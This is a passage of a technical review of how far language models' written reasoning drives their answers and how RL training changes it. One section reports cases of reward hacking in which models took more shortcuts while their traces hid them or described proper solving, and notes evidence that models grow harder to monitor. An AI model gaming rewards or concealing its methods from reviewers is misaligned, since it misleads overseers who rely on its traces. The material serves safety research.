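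Later studies have adapted the filler test to single questions. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) keeps the first few steps and replaces the rest with dots. If the answer stays the same, it classes the replaced steps as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "...", because earlier work had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. Both versions can underestimate what a step does. A model that has written "0.24 × 0.3" may be able to finish the multiplication without writing the product when dots follow, even though it could have relied on the written product in its original response.

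### Scoring one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to measure how much each step contributes to the answer. They stop the trace after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full trace. They do this four times, once for each combination of the step being intact or altered and everything before it being intact or altered. They alter a passage by adding small random amounts to its numbers.

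Let $p(c,x)$ be the recorded probability, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and $x$ is 1 or 0 in the same way for the step itself. The "true-thinking score" is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|p(1,1)-p(1,0)| + |p(0,1)-p(0,0)|\,\Big)$$

The first difference shows whether the model needs this step to reach the answer when the earlier steps are intact. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps support a different one.

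The rectangle trace from the beginning of the report shows why both are useful. The model adds 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 to get 18, then writes, "Wait, let me recheck. 9 + 9 = 18." The table gives invented probabilities that each of two hypothetical models would answer 18, where both models write exactly this text.

| Earlier sum | Recheck | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.980 | 0.980 |
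| Intact | Altered | 0.940 | 0.976 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.100 | 0.116 |

For model A, the recheck raises the probability of 18 by only 0.04 when the earlier sum is intact, so a test that altered this step alone would make it look almost useless. But when the earlier sum is wrong, the recheck raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.04 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.27. For model B, both differences are 0.004, so the score is also 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, so model B's recheck is decorative and model A's isn't. The two traces are identical, and neither model has found the area by a valid method.

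By this measure, decorative steps are common even in strong recent models. On MATH problems, they made up nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks. Few steps mattered a great deal. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

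The researchers checked the score by removing steps and prompting the model again. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They then fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces, pruned by half. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is about 33%.) On GSM8K, its traces also got shorter, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So this model could learn to do without many of its low-scoring steps.

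Still, 60% isn't a good estimate of how much of Qwen's reasoning is superficial. The question stays intact in all four conditions, so a model that can solve the problem from the question alone will score low on every step, and MATH is now easy for the strongest models. The test also forces an answer immediately after the step, which works for calculations but not for decisions. A step like "Let me try another method" produces no new result, and its value lies in what the model writes afterwards, which the score doesn't measure.

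Zhao and colleagues report that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their traces. The two results are hard to compare. The models Zhao and colleagues tested come from different developers and were trained differently, and Kimi-K2.6 has more decorative steps than the much smaller Nemotron. The share of decorative steps also depends on how many steps a model writes. A model that repeats every result can have a higher share than one that doesn't, even if both do the same useful work.

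One of their experiments suggests that a model can be made to use a decorative step it would otherwise ignore. The researchers took the average difference between a model's internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added that difference to its states while it processed a chosen step. One test used AMC problems on which the R1-distilled Qwen model had ignored a corrupted step and answered correctly. With the addition, the model followed the error in 55.0% of these cases, compared with 4.0% when the researchers added a random vector of the same size. The model seems to have an internal signal that controls whether it uses what it has written, and adding the difference strengthened that signal.

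Subtracting the difference had a less clear effect. It made the same model disregard 55.7% of the errors it had previously followed, but a random vector did so for 26.9%. For Nemotron on AIME, the figures were 91.2% and 76.5%, so a random vector was usually enough.

The researchers also tried the addition on decorative self-checks, using cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, the later check was correct, and the model did not use the check and answered wrongly. At best, the addition recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. Evidently, a written check can contain what the model needs to answer correctly without the model using it.

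### Letting the model take a different route

Changing numbers in a trace can produce text that the model would never have written. Resampling avoids this because the model writes the alternatives itself. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to find which steps in a trace matter. The experimenter returns to the point just before a step, samples many continuations, and compares the final answers of continuations that take the step with the answers of those that do something else.

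Suppose a model is halfway through an inadequate method, and the next sentence in its trace is "Let me try another method." An experimenter samples 100 continuations from just before that sentence. The model changes method in 40 of them and reaches the right answer in 30 of those. In the other 60 it keeps the same method and reaches the right answer in 12. Changing method therefore raises accuracy from 20% to 75%. All the continuations start from the same text, so chance decides which ones change method, and the difficulty of the question can't explain the gap. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would probably have shown no effect.

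This method requires many extra responses. At 100 continuations per step, a trace of 50 steps needs 5,000. The experimenter also has to decide which continuations count as taking the step. "This isn't working" may serve the same purpose as "Let me try another method", and if the two are put in different groups, the step will look less important than it is. The comparison also cannot show whether a step is essential if the model takes it in all 100 continuations, because there is no alternative to compare it with.

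### When the model has already made up its mind

Another approach looks at when the answer first appears in an unedited trace. *First Try Matters* (Kang et al., 2025) locates each candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models and compares the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer. The difference is the net effect of later reflection on accuracy.

As their title suggests, the first answer mattered most. Kou and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that reflection after an answer is mostly confirmatory. The models also reflected more after answering easier problems, where it was least needed. On MATH-500, they reached a first answer early and then produced several more, but on the harder AIME problems they spent more of the trace reaching a first answer and reconsidered it less. This looks more like a habit of rechecking than a response to doubt. The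 finding doesn't cover reflection before the first answer, when a change of method is most likely to help.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using a probe, a small network trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). At each point in the trace, they could compare the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave if forced to respond, and with what another model could infer from reading the trace so far.

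The probe could often identify the final answer long before the reader could, especially on the recall questions of MMLU. The model was already confident but kept writing as if the answer were still undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. They found genuine reasoning from the same model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult, multi-step science questions. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

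Backtracking and "aha moments" occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so they were not merely performative. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings, since backtracking on an approach is different from confirming an answer the model already has. It also fits Kou and colleagues' evidence that "wait" became better at separating errors from correct steps during Olmo's RL.

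A probe can show that information about the answer is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The link between backtracking and changes of mind is also between whole responses, so hard questions may produce both without one causing the other at any particular step. An intervention would give better evidence of causation. Kou and colleagues cite one study in which suppressing reflective words reduced RL-trained models' accuracy only slightly, but the models may have gone on rechecking their work without those words.

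### What the tests would find in a trivial trace

The plan to measure distances in the box-and-desk trace would fit any question about which of two objects is closer, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Replacing the plan with dots should make little difference, and a probe should find the answer about as easily before the plan as after it. The trace contains no numbers, so we can't test it by corrupting them. It would almost certainly count as decorative, but that wouldn't explain how the model got its answer.

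One possibility is that the question doesn't need written steps. If the model can identify the nearer object directly from the image, describing how to measure the distances adds nothing. Experiments comparing training with and without written thinking support this for some visual tasks. In Li and colleagues' comparison on spatial questions, described earlier, training without it scored more than six points higher. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) runs RL both ways on visual puzzles, partly because explicit reasoning may harm tasks that rely heavily on perception.

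*Think or Not?* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AITZ, a dataset about operating a phone, and compared its answers with and without thinking, sample by sample. The model was right both ways on 52.1% of the samples and right only without thinking on 14.5%, so it got 66.6% right without thinking. Thinking was therefore often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. These figures don't show whether it helped on balance, because the remaining third includes both samples that needed thinking and samples the model got wrong either way.

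When the researchers told the model to skip thinking on simple questions, it still tended to write out its full reasoning. They concluded that deciding when to think is a separate skill, and taught it during SFT, before RL. Long traces, like short ones, can thus be a habit from fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues' instruct model dropped its long responses during RL, which may have been the right thing to learn for simple questions.

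The same can happen with text. *TongSearch-QR* (2025) found that an explicit thinking stage didn't improve a model trained to reason about search queries. The paper suggests that mathematics and coding benefit more because they require answers in specific formats. A simpler explanation is that mathematics and coding problems involve intermediate results, which the model can keep track of by writing them down.

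Alternatively, the question may take several steps that the model carries out without writing them down. A row of dots didn't improve the answers of Lanham and colleagues' model, so it apparently couldn't use extra tokens for hidden work. But a model also computes through its layers before it produces any token, and newer models can do more of the work there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models reason better without a written trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architectural changes have the same effect.

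draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence for the same relationship and argues that it makes models harder to supervise by reading their traces. The evidence is a correlation between models that also differ in other ways, but the British government's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its own testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

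On a fixed test, better pretraining should make written steps less necessary, so a newer model may write a shorter trace than an older one because it reasons better. But base and instruct versions of the same model share their pretraining, so the ability to solve problems without written steps can't by itself explain why one writes at length after RL and the other doesn't. It can explain why RL doesn't penalize the shorter traces, because if the instruct version can already get the answer without written steps, a one-line trace doesn't lower its reward.

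Researchers could distinguish perception from unwritten reasoning by probing the model's activations for intermediate results. If the model compares the box and the desk by estimating two distances, both estimates should be present in its activations before it answers, and changing one of them should change the answer. A single visual judgement seems the more likely explanation for Zhou and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model. The question requires little else, and OpenAI's finding about better pretraining gives no reason to expect much hidden reasoning from a small model from 2024.

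### Training that changes only what the model writes

RL can change a model's trace without a matching change in how the model solves problems, though the comparison of base and instruct models often treats the first as evidence of the second. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning, and Google's researchers examined a small training run, not part of any production model, to see the effect.

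A shortcut here means a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Over the run, the model took more shortcuts but wrote about them less. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, so someone reading the traces would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common.

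A rough calculation shows that the word count was misleading. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80, or about a tenth. Its use of the associated words fell by 61%, so most of that drop must have come from saying less about each shortcut or using other words.

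Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the model's thoughts as input. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that penalizing the thoughts caused the decline. So the case doesn't show that ordinary RL on checkable answers has this effect, because that kind of reward doesn't depend on what the trace contains.

Traces can also stop matching the solutions without a penalty aimed at their content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes RL on open models that learned to take shortcuts. When the researchers added the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the models still learned the shortcuts, but their traces described solving the problem properly. This may be because the penalty applies to every token, so rewriting a long trace to match the new behaviour would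 incur a much larger penalty than keeping the old trace and changing only the solution.

This second case is closer to the experiments on starting models, most of which include such a penalty, with a particularly strong one in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. A strong penalty can preserve the style of the starting model's traces even after the model has found another way to get its answers. If the starting model wrote careful solutions, the trained model may keep writing them even though it no longer uses them to reach its answers. If the starting model wrote one-line solutions, the trained model may keep writing those even though it now does more work before it answers. A reader can't infer the model's method from the trace in either case.

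Training can also strengthen the connection between the trace and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It made traces more relevant to the final answer, including in models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. A generic plan would receive little reward because it is equally compatible with "box" and "desk". But a trace consisting only of "the desk is closer" would be perfectly informative without containing any reasoning, so the measure needs a separate check on whether the trace helps produce the answer.

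### Comparing models trained from different starting points

None of the step-level studies settles whether RL from an instruct model produces more decorative reasoning than RL from a base model. Kou and colleagues point out that the Kang, Zhao and Boppana studies examined only finished models. Those models had also mostly learned from long traces, so the results can't be attributed to RL, fine-tuning or the starting model.

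Amirizaniani and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. Removing the list of a user's intentions lowered the performance of the models trained from both versions, though the altered prompts may account for much of the drop.

A proper comparison would have to report more than the usual statistic, the share of steps that are decorative, because a model can look like a better reasoner on that measure simply by writing less. Suppose the model trained from a base model writes 20 steps, 12 of them decorative, and the one trained from an instruct model writes only "3 × 6 = 18". The first has 60% decorative steps and the second may have none, even though the first has eight steps that affect its answer and the second has at most one.

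It is better to start by testing the effect of the whole trace. Researchers could measure each trained model's accuracy with its own trace, with no trace, and with a trace written for another question of the same type. Swapping traces is a good test for triviality because a generic trace should work equally well for either question, and the inserted text is still something the model would write. If accuracy falls with the swapped trace but not when the trace is removed, the trace affects the model's answer but isn't needed for accuracy. If accuracy falls in both cases, the original trace contributed something the model couldn't readily replace.

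Both models should be able to answer the test questions correctly equally often without a trace. Otherwise the stronger model's answers will seem to depend less on its reasoning only because it can answer more of the questions without it. The experimenters would also have to try more than one way of forcing an early answer, because a model trained to finish its reasoning first may handle an interruption badly. If that happens more often with one starting point than with the other, the test will measure how well each model handles interruptions.

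## Testing whether the reasoning is correct and carries over to new problems

A model can rely on every step it writes and still reason badly. If a model gets its answer of 18 from the sum in the rectangle trace, the trace passes the causal tests, but the method gives the wrong area for almost any other rectangle. To catch this, researchers can check whether the steps are valid, or set new problems on which only a sound method works. They can also give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, to see whether RL taught it to solve anything it couldn't already solve.

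Most of these experiments compare one model before and after RL, and few compare starting models directly, so applying their results to Zhou and colleagues' claim takes some inference.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of success within $k$ attempts. An estimate from exactly $k$ samples is noisy. Researchers therefore draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate how often a random choice of $k$ of them would include a correct one:

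$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct response. If 2 of 16 responses are correct, pass@1 is 12.5%. Of the 1,820 possible choices of four responses, 1,001 contain no correct response, so pass@4 is 45%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at larger k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But the trained model's average pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and reaches 96% at 128.

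Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other groups had trained by zero-RL. In every model family, the trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. They conclude that RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but that the model also loses some others.

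For code and images, they started from models that had already been fine-tuned, because zero-RL tends to be unstable on those tasks. One of the code models started from an instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, despite having "Zero" in its name. The curves crossed in the same way. If only instruct models gained accuracy without gaining reasoning, RL from base models should have produced better results than these.

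Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, because the base model assigns low perplexity to it. This evidence is weaker, partly because they tested only two problems and partly because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can be low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. If ten tokens in a response of 1,000 each have a probability of one in a thousand, they raise its perplexity by only about 7% compared with ten near-certain tokens, but they make the base model $10^{30}$ times less likely to produce the response.

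Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on R1's traces solved considerably more problems than the base model, however many attempts each had. By this measure, fine-tuning on the traces taught the model to solve new problems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it transfers only the form of reasoning.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the RL-trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts. Its pass@1 eventually exceeded the base model's pass@8, and the gap between its own pass@1 and pass@8 widened during training. If RL had only concentrated the model on solutions it already favoured, that gap should have narrowed.

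Differences in the RL recipe can't easily explain the conflict, because Yue and colleagues used models that Zeng's group had released. But they tested the Qwen2.5 and Llama versions, not the Mistral one. Qwen2.5's base models already checked their work and followed instructions fairly well, so RL may have had less to add. The Mistral curves might also cross beyond 128 responses, since Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 in some tests.

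### Requiring the reasoning to be correct too

With that many attempts, a model can often be right by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A model that could narrow the answer to 100 equally plausible values would need only 128 attempts to reach 72%. On a question with two options, even pass@8 is useless, since guessing scores over 99%.

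Yue and colleagues therefore removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests and read some of the mathematical traces. On GSM8K, they checked questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. At least one response had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model (leaving out an unclear case) and four of six for the trained model. These small samples suggest that the base model's rare successes were mostly not lucky guesses.

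Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion by checking far more responses. One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrongly treats the rhombus as a square and places the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin. These two mistakes lead to 480, which is the correct answer, so ordinary pass@k counts the response as a success.

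The researchers' alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it by zero-RL. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on MATH-500 and another competition set, and gave no improvement on Minerva.

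These results depend on the judgments of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, which checked each trace three times for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts. The researchers report separate results for requiring a trace to pass all three checks, at least two, or at least one.

The rule for combining the judge's three verdicts can matter a great deal when a problem needs only one accepted response to count as solved. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a flawed trace 20% of the time, and a model guesses the right answer in ten of its 1,024 responses. If the verdicts are independent, all three will accept a given flawed trace 0.8% of the time, so the problem has about an 8% chance of counting as solved. If only one verdict has to be favourable, the problem will almost certainly count as solved. The verdicts are also unlikely to be independent,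 because the same model reads the same text each time and will probably miss an error it doesn't understand all three times.

Wrong acceptances would mostly help whichever model guesses more, so they would shrink the gap that Wen and colleagues found. Wrong rejections are more worrying, since the judge may have rejected valid base-model traces for being untidy or leaving out steps. The researchers read cases where a model got the right answer but the judge accepted none of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. Those are the right cases to check, but the researchers don't report an error rate. Kou and colleagues' audit showed that a judge can make far more errors on one model's text than on another's. The same judge might also reject a correct one-line response from an instruct model as incomplete, when the fault may lie only in the presentation.

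### How a reward for answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain why RL could improve reasoning that it doesn't check. Let $p$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. With a large group of responses, the average GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

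where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training favours correct reasoning.

If 20% of responses reason correctly, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the advantages are +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. On a question with two options, flawed reasoning gives the right answer about half the time, which raises $\beta$ to 0.5 and cuts the advantages to +0.65 and −0.16. If the model can answer as reliably from the image without reasoning as it can by reasoning, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and both advantages are zero. That may have been the case for Zhou and colleagues' questions, whichever model RL started from.

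The same mechanism stops working once the answers are all correct, which leaves RL no way to remove any errors that remain in the reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. For the median question in this group, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. This run started from a base model, so some unsound reasoning can survive RL even in a model that was never instruction-tuned.

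They also tested the quality of the traces by fine-tuning fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from successive stages of RL. Later traces produced more accurate models, even when the judge had found errors in those traces, and a model trained on the final traces matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on a single attempt. This test compares the stages without relying on the judge, but the models could also have improved by learning a better way to open their responses, since Wang and colleagues showed that a two-token cue can make a large difference.

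For models already trained on long traces, the results depended on the subject. In mathematics, RL after distillation from R1 gave no clear advantage at large $k$, even when the reasoning had to be correct. In competitive programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible, two RL-trained models kept their lead over the distilled model they started from. Yue and colleagues had found that a different distilled model lost its advantage on code after RL, so the training recipe probably matters. Neither paper applies the stricter measure to an ordinary instruct model before and after RL, which would test Zhou and colleagues' claim much more directly.

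### How many different solutions survive training

Pass@k doesn't show how many different ways a model can solve a problem. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 responses per problem from four kinds of model: a base model, a zero-RL model, a model fine-tuned on R1's traces, and a model fine-tuned on such traces and then trained with RL. It then grouped responses whose text overlapped heavily and counted the groups, separately for right and wrong answers.

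RL reduced the number of distinct wrong responses whether it started from the base model or the fine-tuned one. It also reduced the number of distinct right ones. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces increased the number of distinct right responses, but many wrong ones remained. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning adds new solutions and RL then removes bad ones, which would explain why developers usually do them in that order.

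Changes in accuracy alone explain part of this pattern. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the number of wrong responses among 256 falls from about 205 to 102, so there are fewer to group. A more accurate fine-tuned model also has more right responses to group. The fall in distinct right responses after RL is stronger evidence, because it happened while accuracy was rising. The grouping also compares sequences of characters, so one method written in two very different ways can count as two solutions. R1's traces are long and conversational, so their wording can vary a lot.

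The researchers then sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 types and ranked the types by how often each model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RL made the fall about 2.5 times steeper, concentrating the model's reasoning on fewer kinds of step, while trace fine-tuning reduced the steepness to about a third. For example, if a model's ten most common types made up 18% of its sentences, a fall 2.5 times as steep would raise that share to 39%.

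RL narrowed both the base models and the fine-tuned ones, so these results don't support the idea that it explores from a base model but only refines a fine-tuned one. However, the models came from different public projects, with different data and amounts of training. The fine-tuned ones had also learned from long traces, so an ordinary instruct model could behave differently.

### Test questions the model already knew

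If a model has seen a test question in training, it may recall the answer or even a whole solution, so a high score or a valid trace is little evidence of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving models only the beginning of each question. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. It then worked out the correct answer, 7.

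The table shows how often two base models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions. It could not complete questions from tests published after its release, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

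Contamination also affects the argument over pass@k. A base model that recalls a solution once in a thousand attempts gets full credit at large $k$, and many of Yue and colleagues' results come from Qwen2.5 models on older tests. Base models may therefore look more capable than they are, which fits the clearer gap that Wen and colleagues found on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues also ran RL on both versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base version improved a lot on MATH-500 and the instruct version only marginally. This difference doesn't show that only the base version learned to reason, since its starting score was low largely because the researchers used a chat format it hadn't been trained to use. Without that format, and when it always chose the most likely next token, the base model scored about as well before RL as it did after. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar point about several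 RL papers, arguing that a gain in reasoning ability should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that RL still works for some models when the rewards are random. It shouldn't if RL teaches reasoning by rewarding correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with five different rewards.

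| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

The unhelpful rewards seldom improved Llama or OLMo 2 models. In OLMo 2, only the correct answers produced a large gain.

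The researchers trace part of Qwen's improvement to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. It got 60.9% of those responses right and 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with Python to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without Python had stayed the same, that increase would have added about ten points, roughly half of the gain. The other half needs another explanation, such as fewer repetitive responses.

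Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%. Like Wang and colleagues' two-token cue, this produced without any training much of the improvement that had looked like learning.

Random rewards can favour an existing habit because of GRPO's clipping rule, which sets limits around each token's current probability. When random updates push the probability below the lower limit, the rule tends to bring it back up, and when they push it above the upper limit, the rule tends to bring it down. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 can drift between 0.4 and 0.6 before either correction applies. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction applies. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably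 improved performance, and results rose or fell by chance from run to run.

Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think that what it strengthens is memory. They generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. (The correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so some of this improvement may be better approximation. An answer of 8,500 when the true value is 8,586 would earn nearly half a point.)

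There is evidence both that the model reasons and that it recalls memorized answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar questions were changed, which it couldn't have done by recalling answers. But random and wrong-answer rewards each added about ten points on AIME 2024, which the model had partly memorized. On AIME 2025, no reward except the one for correct answers added more than 4.5 points. The tests are so small that the gap between these gains is about two questions. Later papers still disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats clipped training under random rewards as mainly a change in entropy, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that it switches the model from reasoning to memorized answers.

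One model in Shao and colleagues' study shows how fine-tuning can be superficial. OLMo 2's 7B base model never wrote Python on these problems. After SFT, it wrote Python in 98% of its responses and got 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the responses without Python. The 40% is based on only about ten responses, but other results also suggest that writing Python hurt the model's accuracy. RL with correct rewards made the fine-tuned model write less Python as its accuracy rose. Rewarding any boxed answer lowered its score, but the same reward raised it by 8.9 points when responses with Python earned nothing. SFT had apparently taught the model a form of reasoning that it couldn't use, as critics of fine-tuning would expect. But RL on checkable answers then reduced the habit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL only reinforces whatever style a fine-tuned model already has.

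The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at the machine-learning conference ICML recommends including such rewards as a control in future experiments. Zhou and colleagues' experiment would have benefited from this control. If their base model had improved nearly as much when rewarded only for using the right tags, its gain on CV-Bench would be weak evidence that it had learned to reason.

### When a correct reward doesn't carry over

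Even a correct reward can rise during training without a matching improvement on other tests. Yu and colleagues call this a deceptive reward. They trained vision-language models with GRPO on 5,000 and 10,000 questions, giving 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the format. In both runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy on We-Math, a visual mathematics test, fell.

The simplest explanation is overfitting, since the model earns the reward on its training questions and We-Math contains different ones. Learning the format could also raise the reward slightly. Both explanations could hold even if the model's traces weren't empty from the start. But the result means that a rising reward curve, which several comparisons of base and instruct models rely on, can't show which version has learned something it can use on new problems.

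### Altered and unfamiliar problems

A more direct test is to change a problem so that a memorized solution no longer works. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters on standard mathematics tests, altered problems, and a set of medical calculations called MedCalc. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 responses was correct.

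On MedCalc, the base version outscored the instruct version in six of the eight pairs. For example, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 70.1% and its instruct version 60.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, with its instruct version scoring 65.8% and its base version 63.0%. On GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, the instruct versions of Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2 scored more than 30 points below their base versions. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes models rely on familiar prompts without making their reasoning more robust.

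This is hard to accept, partly because the researchers sampled the two kinds of model differently. They started the base models' 20 responses from different likely first tokens, but sampled the instruct models' 20 responses at random. This could help the base models considerably, because the opening can greatly change a response and an instruct model may begin nearly all 20 alike. The researchers leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

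Some of the scores also look wrong. Kimi-K2's instruct version solved 94% of MATH-500, but the reported gap implies that it solved only about 68% of GSM8K's much easier problems. It solved 95.8% of them with eight worked examples in the prompt, so the low score more likely reflects how it presented its answers than a failure to reason. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have the two largest gaps on MedCalc. Their base models come from different developers, but the paper reports identical scores for them in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error. The gaps also depended on the grading program, with Qwen3-14B's base version ahead on MATH-500 by 10.8 points under one program and 0.8 points under another.

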